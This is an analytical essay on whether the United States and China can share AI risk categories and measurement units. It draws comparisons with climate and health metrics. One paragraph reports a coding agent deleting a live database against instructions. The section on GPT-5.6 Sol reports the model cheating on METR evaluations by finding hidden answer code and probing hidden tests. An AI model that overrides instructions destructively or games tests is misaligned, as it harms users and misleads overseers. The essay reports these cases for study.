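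The report counts an event as an "AI incident" only if it causes some harm, such as injury, property loss or disruption to infrastructure, so an agent that breaks out of a test and does no damage might not count. The report does, however, treat sharing near misses as a sign that a country is prepared. It also excludes all military uses, which makes it easier for rival governments to discuss but leaves out the subject on which Trump and Xi came closest to an understanding in Shenzhen.

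Xiao proposes using the three groups of risks in the *International AI Safety Report* as the agenda for talks between the United States and China, starting with cyber and biological misuse. She describes the first group as misuse by "nonstate actors", but the report's category is malicious use in general. The change is probably sensible diplomacy, because neither government will discuss its own hackers, but it also excludes much of what each government fears from the other.

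### Political values in Chinese and American tests

A heading in China's 2025 white paper on national security puts political security first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied the same priority to AI in an article posted on 13 September 2026. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he named six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime.

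Chen warned that "hostile forces" could use generated text, fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as calling this a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned of cyberattacks, foreign spying, data leaks through foreign AI products and changes in warfare. None of the risks China Daily reports him raising involves a machine escaping human control. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that he accused countries that lead in AI of using national security as a reason to restrict technology and monopolise standards.

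Two weeks later, Liu Chong, whose think tank has ties to Chen's ministry, published his proposal for shared terms, which did not include regime security. This suggests that Chinese specialists can offer foreigners a narrower list than their government uses at home, though without committing the ministry to it.

The official framework is broader than Liu's list. The Korean outlet OhmyNews reports that the 2026 edition covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and classes supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI. The 2024 edition had a similar item on export restrictions. Chip shortages are a real problem for Chinese developers, but American officials could hardly accept a common list that includes American trade policy as an AI hazard.

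China's chatbot standard puts "core socialist values" first and sets numerical tests for them. Eight of its risks come under that heading, including inciting subversion, damaging the national image and promoting terrorism. Under the 2024 version, testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Developers also keep one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

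American officials also have a political test. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. Most measured performance, cost or security, but one measured how often the models' answers to politically sensitive questions in English and Chinese repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones.

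The ratio alone does not show how common the problem was, since something four times as frequent may still be rare. Results can also vary with the language of the test. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English.

The Chinese and American tests differ. In practice, Chinese developers have to pass theirs before offering a chatbot to the public, while CAISI's score is not a condition of release. CAISI also tested for inaccurate claims, which are false regardless of who objects to them. But its choice of claims was political, since a model that repeated misleading statements by American officials would have lost no points on that benchmark.

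The White House had asked for this kind of test in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for evaluating Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. An executive order issued the same day required federal agencies to buy language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it cited diversity policies as an example of ideology. American risk categories can therefore change after an election even if the models stay the same.

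### What a comparison of documents found

McGlynn and Ding reported considerable overlap between American and Chinese documents, based on a study they wrote with six colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). In April 2024, the team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, draft laws, standards and company papers. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line and marked 430 passages that described a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

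A "strong" grade meant that most or all of the material agreed, and a "moderate" grade meant that there was agreement but also important differences. Of the eight risks, only poor reliability and giving users too little information about a system were graded strong. Five were graded moderate: poor robustness in unusual conditions, bias, the difficulty of explaining what models do, weak cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities". Privacy was graded weak. The two countries' approaches to governing AI overlapped less than their descriptions of its risks.

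Agreement was thus strongest on software reliability, which no government opposes. The "dangerous capabilities" category matters more for the talks, and its moderate grade is an average of very different results. The overlap was fairly strong on chemical and biological weapons. American documents discussed autonomous and self-replicating models much more than Chinese ones did, and the Chinese documents rarely described persuasion as a dangerous capability.

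Some of this is out of date because much of the American material came from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. By contrast, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second edition of the Chinese framework, along with the Party's continuing focus on information content.

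The choice of headings is a deeper problem. The researchers adapted a list from Georgetown University, and their eight risks did not include political instability or ideological content. If they had started from the Chinese standard, they would have had to grade the overlap on core socialist values, and they would have found much less agreement overall. The choice was reasonable because they were looking for promising topics, but it means that "overlap on most risks" refers to most of the risks on an American list.

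Even when countries' documents mention the same risk, the overlap may not last. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024 but that a later draft dropped the reference. They acknowledge that published texts may not show how officials apply them. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. He may be right, but how a risk is framed often determines how it is tested.

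### Why no category is free of values

Philosophers of science have given two reasons to doubt that negotiators could avoid the problem by leaving politics out and listing only scientific categories.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their ordinary work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said we should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A laboratory makes the same kind of decision when it declares a model "safe".

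Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them. This is good advice for AI, though it has limits. Two governments could agree on an estimate that a model has a 5% chance of helping an amateur make a weapon, even if only one of them considers that risk unacceptable.

But somebody still has to choose which outcome the probability refers to. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher at Cambridge, uses the term *mixed claims* for empirical claims in which at least one variable depends on a value judgement. A questionnaire might be used to test whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier, but testing whether they harm teenagers' development also requires a view of how teenagers ought to develop, which data cannot provide.

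In public health, for example, the WHO's classification of diseases listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1990. Even if doctors had counted the diagnoses accurately and rival governments had checked each other's totals, the figures would still have rested on the judgement that these people were ill.

Alexandrova would let scientists keep making mixed claims, but she wants them to state the value judgements openly, check whether they are controversial and consult the people affected. A baseline for AI could follow this advice by stating, beside each category, whose interests count as harmed. Its drafters would then have to specify whether "information integrity" protects citizens who want accurate news or a government that wants to stay in power.

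### Agreeing for different reasons

A good reply to all this is that people can share a category without sharing the values behind it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 1995 about *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people settle a practical question without agreeing on the justification. One person wants to protect an endangered species because God made it, and another because it may yield a medicine. They can support the same law without discussing their reasons.

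The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked in a similar way in the late 1940s. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

The American political philosopher John Rawls used *overlapping consensus* to mean a more demanding kind of agreement, in which citizens of different faiths each find moral reasons within their own beliefs to support the same principles of justice. He distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power makes it convenient. A list of AI risks shared by the United States and China would be much closer to a truce. This is not a reason to reject the list, since truces save lives, but either side could be expected to reopen it when its position improved.

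Sunstein's idea is therefore the better fit, but agreement without shared reasons works only while the parties' different reasons lead to the same conclusion. When they disagree about a new case, they have to return to the reasons they left out.

### Biological weapons, loss of control and disinformation

Biological weapons are the easiest harm to include. The United States and China both belong to the 1972 convention that bans them, and an epidemic would threaten either government whatever its politics, so the two do not need to agree on why mass death is bad.

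The differences reappear when these harms are measured. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese safety benchmark that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. The benchmark in effect tested whether the model said something forbidden. Biden's order focused on how much an AI system adds to what a person could already find on the internet. A model that recites a dangerous fact from standard textbooks fails the content test, though it gives an attacker almost no help. Another model may be far more dangerous but pass the same test, because it refuses every question that mentions weapons yet helps a stranger fix a failed laboratory procedure. The two governments could solve this by agreeing to report the results of both kinds of test, which wouldn't require either to give up any principle.

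Loss of control looks promising for a similar reason. Some American researchers fear human extinction, while Chinese officials, according to The Standard, have generally seen AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern. Both groups have reason to want machines to obey people. NDTV reports that the Chinese framework has included this danger since 2024, when it said that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The preface to TC260's 2026 edition adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself and that its speed and direction may need watching.

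"Loss of control" can cover events of very different severity. China's rules for AI agents, issued in May 2026, list "operational loss of control" beside ordinary faults such as poisoned data. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had told it to pause changes. The World Internet Conference cites this case as an example of the risks of putting agents into business processes. It might well count as an operational loss of control, but people could still stop the agent. If China reported every such accident and the United States reported only systems that nobody could switch off, China would appear to have hundreds of cases and the United States none.

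A joint text should also make clear who is supposed to be in control. Chinese policy asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", a phrase that alarmed foreign technology companies in 2015 because banking rules used it to favour equipment that China could inspect or make itself. "Under human control" is safer wording, provided the text also states that a named operator can stop the system.

Agreement for different reasons fails on disinformation. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, lists large-scale persuasion among four risks that "nobody disputes". Chen's article shows that China fears it, but some of the content Chen fears is political criticism that an American court would protect. Some of the statements CAISI tested for are, in turn, protected by Chinese law. If a user asked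 a chatbot what happened in Beijing in June 1989 and it correctly answered that soldiers killed protesters, it would fail the Chinese standard. A model trained to avoid that answer could lose points with CAISI. Under a shared category called "disinformation", each government would report as incidents answers that the other considers accurate.

The shared categories can still include parts of this subject. Both governments object when a criminal clones an official's voice to steal money, and they can count such cases as fraud without agreeing on which political claims are true. Siddiqui and colleagues also found significant overlap on labelling AI-generated material so that people can trace where it came from. A label can show that a machine made a video without indicating whether the video is accurate, so governments that would never agree on its accuracy can still accept the label. Negotiators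 would have to settle how much the label reveals. Identifying the model helps viewers, but if the label also identifies the user, police can use it to find people who joke about the president.

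## How a common unit is built, and the value choices inside it

Two governments that agree to count both AI fraud and AI cyberattacks still need a common unit to add them up. They need one, too, to judge whether AI did more damage this year than last, or whether one model is more dangerous than another, because these comparisons involve different kinds of harm. In 1998 the American sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens analysed the making of such units as *commensuration*, the comparison of different things by a common metric. Prices, for example, put bread and haircuts on one scale, and exam marks do the same for an essay on *Hamlet* and a geometry proof.

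Commensuration turns differences of kind into differences of amount, so an official can compare two countries' emissions without knowing whether they came from cows or power stations. But somebody has to decide what to leave out, and the people affected may object to the comparison itself rather than to the figure. Espeland studied a dam proposed by the US government in Arizona that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. Officials could put a value on the land and offer to pay it. The Yavapai answered that the land had no price, so a higher offer could not satisfy them. The government abandoned the dam in 1981.

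In any field, people who build a common unit generally collect inputs, choose a formula, use judgement to settle what the data leave open, and then see what happens when governments rely on the result. Climate negotiators and health statisticians took these steps decades ago, and METR, a US research nonprofit that tests AI models, is taking them now.

### Methane and carbon dioxide

Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. To get that figure, they multiply the tonnes of each gas by its *global warming potential* (GWP). This is the warming effect of one tonne of the gas, summed over a chosen period, divided by that of one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period.

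The period matters because methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down in about 12 years on average, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Methane's factor is therefore about 81 over 20 years but about 28 over 100.

Suppose country A, which has many cattle and rice fields, emits 10 million tonnes of methane and 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Country B burns coal and emits 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. With the 100-year factor, A's total is 10 × 28 + 100, or 380 million tonnes, slightly less than B's. With the 20-year factor, the same emissions and the same physics give A a total of 10 × 81 + 100, or 910 million tonnes, more than twice B's.

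In 1990 the IPCC published factors for comparing greenhouse gases over 20, 100 and 500 years, and described these periods as candidates for discussion with no special significance. The Kyoto negotiators chose 100 years in 1997. In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC found no scientific argument for preferring 100 years to other periods and called the choice a value judgement, because it depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times. Someone who fears what warming will do by 2050 has a reason to prefer 20 years, the period New York State chose in its 2019 climate law.

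The negotiators also had to decide what to do when scientists revised the factors. For Kyoto's first targets they fixed methane at 21, a figure from the IPCC's 1995 assessment, and agreed that later revisions would apply only to later targets. A new estimate therefore could not make a country miss a target it had already met. Under the Paris Agreement countries use 28, from the 2013 assessment. That assessment also gave a figure of 34, which includes the extra carbon that land and oceans release as methane warms the planet. Using 34 over the same 100-year period, A's total would be 440 million tonnes and would overtake B's.

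Governments have argued over alternatives for years in talks on "common metrics". Brazil, which has one of the world's largest cattle herds, favoured *global temperature change potential* (GTP), which compares the temperature at the end of the period instead of adding up the warming along the way. Little of methane's effect remains after a century, so its 100-year factor falls to about 4 under GTP. The Paris rules allow countries to report GTP figures as a supplement, and a 2022 decision extended the factor of 28 to reporting under the UNFCCC itself until governments decide otherwise. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026) shows that common metrics were not on the agenda for the June 2026 session of the treaty's technical body, where the only methodological items were a data interface and fuel for international aviation and shipping. The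 UNFCCC gave no reason for the omission, which does not mean that the argument is over.

Myles Allen of the University of Oxford and colleagues proposed GWP*, the most serious scientific challenge to the current unit. They point out that a herd of constant size adds little further warming, because its new methane roughly replaces the old methane that breaks down. A power station that emits carbon dioxide at a constant rate, by contrast, keeps adding to the amount in the atmosphere. GWP* therefore depends mainly on how a country's methane emissions have changed. In a 2019 version, the analyst multiplies today's methane emissions by 4, subtracts 3.75 times the emissions of 20 years ago, and multiplies the result by 28.

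The table applies each method to country A. Country B emits only carbon dioxide, so its total is 400 million tonnes throughout.

| Method | Country A's total (million tonnes) | Larger emitter |
|---|---|---|
| GWP over 20 years (81) | 910 | A |
| GWP over 100 years (28) | 380 | B |
| GWP over 100 years with carbon feedbacks (34) | 440 | A |
| GTP at 100 years (4) | 140 | B |
| GWP*, if A's methane has been constant for 20 years | 170 | B |
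| GWP*, if A's methane has risen from zero | 1,220 | A |
| GWP*, if A's methane has fallen from 12 million tonnes | −40 | B |

The last two rows show why GWP* is controversial. Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner (2019) argued that it is unfair when applied to individual countries. A rich country with a large, old cattle industry can trim its herd and appear to be removing carbon dioxide from the air, while a poor country that builds its first herd is assigned very high emissions. Supporters of GWP* replied that it describes how emissions affect temperature, and that who should cut emissions is a separate question. That is a fair account of the physics, but governments mostly want national totals to decide who should cut.

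Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, had made a more basic objection in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). The World Resources Institute in Washington had ranked India, China and Brazil among the five largest emitters. Agarwal and Narain asked how anyone could equate carbon dioxide from cars in Europe and North America with methane from the draught cattle and rice fields of subsistence farmers. They considered the first a luxury and the second necessary for survival. They objected to adding the two together at all, so no choice of period would have satisfied them. They also proposed giving every person an equal share of the Earth's capacity to absorb these gases.

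A unit of warming should still count a poor farmer's methane like anyone else's, since poverty does not change how much heat the methane traps. The objection is much stronger against using the total to measure blame. The 1992 climate treaty in effect separated the two questions by having countries report all their emissions and dealing with fairness through the principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Negotiators on AI could likewise keep a unit narrow and argue about fairness when they assign duties.

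### Death and illness in one number

Health statisticians have a harder comparison to make, between dying and being ill. In the early 1990s, Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez developed the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) for a study of the world's diseases and injuries backed by the World Bank and the WHO. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total for a disease has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

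For the first part, statisticians count how many more years each person who died could have expected to live. For the second, they multiply the time people spend with a condition by its *disability weight*, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A woman's death 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and a man's 10 years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as 2.

The first part contains a moral choice. The statisticians measure every death against the same long life expectancy, so a death at 40 counts as much in Chad as in Japan. If they used each country's own life expectancy, deaths in poor countries would count for less because people there die younger.

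The original formula included two more judgements that many people found harder to accept. One was age weighting, which made a year of life at 25 count about twice as much as a year at 70, on the grounds that young adults support children and the old. The other was a 3% annual discount on future years, which economists commonly apply to money. The discount greatly reduced the extra weight given to children's deaths. Undiscounted, the death of a newborn who loses 80 years counts for a third more than that of a 20-year-old who loses 60, but the discount reduces these losses to about 30 and 28 years.

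Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson criticised both practices in 1997, and the Global Burden of Disease Study 2010 dropped them. Its leaders wanted the DALY to measure lost health rather than a person's value to society. The revision made the unit easier to defend, but analysts had to recalculate old figures before comparing them with new ones.

Disability weights remained, because a DALY cannot be calculated without them. In the 1990s, these weights came largely from small panels of health professionals. Joshua Salomon and colleagues (2012) instead surveyed about 30,000 members of the public, through household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and a survey on the internet. Interviewers described two people with different health problems in plain language and asked which of them was healthier. The researchers used the answers to many such comparisons to rank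 220 conditions.

Salomon and colleagues then compared each survey's results with the combined results of all the surveys. The correlation was at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of results rose and fell exactly together. The people surveyed led very different lives, so this agreement is impressive, and it is probably the best evidence in any of these fields that people in different countries can share a value judgement.

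Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, pointed out limits of the study in an article that accused it of overstating international agreement. The researchers compared each survey with combined data that included that same survey, which raises the correlations. "Healthier" is also a vague word. Most people will agree that someone with a cold is healthier than someone with advanced cancer, but calculating DALYs requires an estimate of how many colds are as bad as one death. For that, the researchers relied on extra questions in the internet survey, whose respondents were unusually well educated. Answers from households in Tanzania and Peru helped to rank the conditions but did not determine how bad each one was compared with death.

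The exact weights can change which policy looks best. The older weight for blindness was about 0.6, and the 2012 weight was about 0.2. Suppose a health ministry can either prevent 1,000 people from spending 20 years blind or prevent 100 deaths that would each occur 60 years early. Preventing the deaths saves 6,000 DALYs. Preventing the blindness saves 12,000 with the old weight but about 4,000 with the new one, so the new weight makes preventing the deaths the better choice. Small changes in wording can also change a weight substantially. The weight for complete deafness rose from 0.03 in 2012 to about 0.2 in an update three years later, after researchers rewrote the description that respondents heard.

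Researchers could try the same method on AI by asking people in China, the United States and elsewhere whether it is worse for a city's hospitals to lose their computers for a day or for 1,000 families to lose their savings to voice-cloning scams. Answers might be as similar across countries as they were for illness, but they would probably differ much more if the questions included a chatbot that criticises the government.

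### METR's time horizon

AI has no unit of harm with a comparable history. The closest thing it has to a common unit measures what models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different kinds of task.

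The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into classes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigns each task a length. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at a task between them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For the 29% of tasks with no valid timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

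METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number *a* is higher for more capable models, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. If a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope, *b*, of 0.6, its odds are even at 240 minutes and improve by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length halves. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, which takes about 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

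Choosing a success rate is thus rather like choosing a 20-year or 100-year period for methane. This model can handle four-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, but an employer who needs 80% can rely on it only for tasks of less than an hour. The same curve gives little more than a minute at 99%, though it is not trustworthy that far from the middle of the data. The 50% rate may be more relevant to a safety official, because an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a reliable tool.

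The name can also mislead readers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for a machine. *Is there a half-life* notes that AI fails at some simple spatial tasks that take people very little time, and quickly does other tasks that would take people extremely long. Nguyen and Fithian checked how well human time predicts difficulty within METR's own tasks, using results from 26 AI models. Human time predicts difficulty well overall, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the difficulty for AI hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are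 tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Their alternative curve, which can bend, predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight-line version. The biggest changes were for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They did not dispute the exponential trend, but they found no reason to assume that the relationship will stay roughly straight when METR adds longer tasks. Other researchers have found that how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of AI success in understanding videos and in a broad range of paid work.

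Another of their findings changes what "50%" means in practice. If repeated attempts at the same task were independent, as the simple curve assumes, a model would give the same result every time on about 60% of the tasks, but the observed figure was 83%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore often succeeds at some four-hour tasks on every attempt and fails at others on every attempt. Someone who needs a particular task done cannot learn from the horizon which kind it is.

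### When the model cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed in June 2026 how much a single rule can matter. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. For example, Sol found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task, and in others it used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

METR then had to decide how to count these attempts. If it counted them as failures, its standard practice, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it excluded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

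Each rule has some merit. A company that wants working software should treat a cheat as a failure, because the work isn't done. A security official may be more worried by a model that can break into the marking system than by one that can't. Throwing the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed, so this compromise is less neutral than it looks.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four to seven months, that is one and a half to nearly three years of progress. If an American laboratory reported a horizon of 11 hours and a Chinese one reported 100, officials could not tell which model was ahead without knowing how each laboratory had counted cheating. METR relied instead on other evidence, including OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly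 beyond the best existing models.

### From a Berkeley chart to United Nations reports

International bodies have adopted the time horizon anyway. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body with 40 members from all regions, published its *Preliminary Report* in July, which cites the time horizon in the summary and plots it in a chart. The chart shows horizons doubling every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024. The panel's members include two scientists from China, two from the United States and one from Russia, all serving in a personal capacity. The UN's web page describes the report as "a common scientific starting point for discussion".

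The World Internet Conference also used the measure in its November report, with data from METR. Chinese institutions led the writing of that report, so an American chart has become part of their assessment without any negotiation. The *International AI Safety Report* also cites a study that found a seven-month doubling for some software tasks, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

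This is quite an achievement for a measure that first appeared in March 2025. It probably succeeded because everybody understands how long an hour is. Governments can also use it without accepting a claim about whose political system is better. METR published its data, so Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate the results without asking permission.

However, the meaning of the measure has already begun to shift. The UN panel's summary carefully refers to the length of "certain software tasks", but the caption to its chart describes the measure as one of complexity. UN News (2026) then reported that the "complexity of tasks" was doubling every few months, without mentioning software. The World Internet Conference labelled its chart correctly and repeated METR's caution about estimates beyond 16 hours, but wrote in the text that the time horizons over which AI systems "can operate" are growing,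 which suggests the reading that METR warns against.

Nguyen and Fithian report that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped alert the world to climate change. The comparison is apt as a hope for what the chart might do politically, but too generous as a description of the measurement. The Keeling Curve tracks a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks somebody chose.

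### The Epoch index and the OECD indicators

The UN panel's chart appears beside another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining about 40 AI tests into one scale. Because few models have results for every test, Epoch estimates test difficulty and model ability together. A model gains more from a good score on a hard test than on an easy one, much as a chess player's rating rises more after beating a strong opponent. By this measure, progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024.

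A point on the index has no meaning outside it. Epoch set the scale by giving two models fixed scores of 130 and 150, as the Celsius scale gives fixed values to freezing and boiling water. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130, any more than 23°C is 15% hotter than 20°C. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can combine many kinds of test because it does not tie them to something like human time, but that this makes the result harder to interpret. An ambassador who can imagine a four-hour task will struggle to imagine what a score of 150 means.

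The OECD, by contrast, chose not to produce a single number. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI separately on nine human abilities, including language, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, with the fifth equivalent to human performance. The first edition put AI at about level 2 or 3 on most of them, based on systems available in late 2024. Separate ratings keep information that an average would hide, such as the difference between a model that writes well and a robot that cannot fold a shirt. But experts have to judge each level, which takes time, and AI has changed a lot since late 2024.

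### Why capability is not risk

None of these measures shows how much harm to expect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes risk as a relationship between a hazard, the likelihood that something goes wrong and the size of the resulting harm. A capability test covers only part of the hazard, and neither the likelihood nor the size of the harm.

A more capable AI model can pose less risk than a weaker one. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model once to help attack a hospital's computers. The more capable model would succeed in 60% of the attacks, but it refuses 99 requests out of 100, so it makes about six attacks possible. The weaker model would succeed in only 20%, but anyone can download it and remove its refusals, so it makes about 200 possible. An analyst would also have to subtract the attacks the people could have carried out without AI and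 allow for how well the hospital defends itself. The World Internet Conference similarly warns that a model's size does not determine its risk by itself, because specialised skills, access to tools and the way systems work together also matter.

The three units therefore describe different stages on the way to harm. DALYs count deaths and illness that have happened. Carbon dioxide equivalent weights emissions by the warming they will cause, while other studies cover the resulting floods and failed harvests. A time horizon comes earlier still, since it describes an AI system before anyone has decided how to use it.

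Engineers in other industries can estimate the risk of an accident by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. The American nuclear regulator published a study in 1975 that did this for reactors, using failures such as a stuck valve or a lost power supply. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explain why this method is difficult to apply to AI. A reactor has a limited number of parts and one job, while a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed and may produce a wrong answer that looks right. They compare two proposals, one that estimates the probability of each step in a scenario and one that uses a network of linked probabilities to set limits, but they found no agreement on good practice.

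Capability still matters because it can limit some dangers. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, mainly because the model did not seem capable enough. METR tested capability more than the model's tendency to misbehave because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for now. If a model cannot do a dangerous task at all, governments do not need to worry about it attempting that task. Once it can, they also need to know who has access to the model, how it tends to behave and what it could damage.

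## Who supplies the data and who can check it

Governments that agree on a unit still need figures, and most figures about a country come from its own government. Under *self-reporting*, a state measures its own emissions, deaths or AI incidents and publishes the results. Under *outside review*, foreign or international experts examine the state's records and methods. Under *independent measurement*, someone else produces a figure without relying on the state's count. For example, a restaurant can keep its own log of fridge temperatures, show the log to an inspector, or let the inspector measure the temperatures.

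Self-reporting requires the least disclosure from a secretive government, because officials choose what to release. Outside review requires more, since reviewers want to know how officials reached a number, and the answer may expose a failing hospital or a badly run ministry. Independent measurement requires no cooperation from the government if it can be done with an instrument in another country. But if it can only be done by entering a building and examining the computers, it requires more access than most governments will give to a rival.

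### Emissions inventories and the Paris reports

For most sources in a national emissions inventory, officials calculate emissions instead of measuring them. They estimate how much of each activity took place, such as burning coal or keeping cattle, and multiply it by an *emission factor*, the amount of gas that each unit of the activity releases. A country that burns 100 million tonnes of coal, at 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, reports 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

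Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries submit these inventories with a *biennial transparency report* on their progress. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) explains that an inventory consists of tables in a common format and a document that describes the methods. A team of experts then reviews the submission, and other governments discuss the country's progress with it. The experts can ask the country to explain any mismatch between the coal in the tables and the coal it mined and imported. They cannot visit a power station uninvited, and the rules forbid them to judge whether the country's target is ambitious enough.

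By 31 October 2026, 137 parties had submitted a first report, according to *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. The reports cover about 85% of global emissions, up from about 75% in April 2025, when UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) counted just over 100 reports. The information is old, though, since WAM gives the reporting period for the first round as 2020 to 2022.

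Most countries had to file their first reports under the Paris Agreement by the end of 2024, but the poorest countries and small island states could choose whether to file. At the end of May 2026, 14 compulsory reports were still missing, according to the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026). The penalty for filing late is mild. If a report is a year late, UN officials arrange for the country to attend the discussion with other governments anyway. Second reports are due by 31 December 2026, and China, India and Russia had not filed theirs by 20 May, seven months before the deadline.

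### The quarrel at Copenhagen

The mildness goes back to the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, where the United States wanted outsiders to be able to check China's emission cuts. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020 if all the major economies were open about what they were doing. Barack Obama told the conference that an agreement would be hollow unless countries shared information on whether they were keeping their commitments. Chinese officials replied that China was paying for its own cuts and would accept dialogue, but not intrusive checks that infringed its sovereignty.

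The compromise let China verify its own actions and report the results every two years. Other countries could then hold "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Actions funded by foreign donors would face international verification. These terms allowed Obama to say he had won transparency and Premier Wen Jiabao to say no inspectors were coming.

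The Paris system still uses a version of that wording. EnviroNews Nigeria describes the system's expert reviews, of which there were 50 in 2024 and 2025, as "respectful of national sovereignty". The United States got less than it asked for, but Chinese officials now file inventories in a common format and answer questions about them, which they did not do in 2009.

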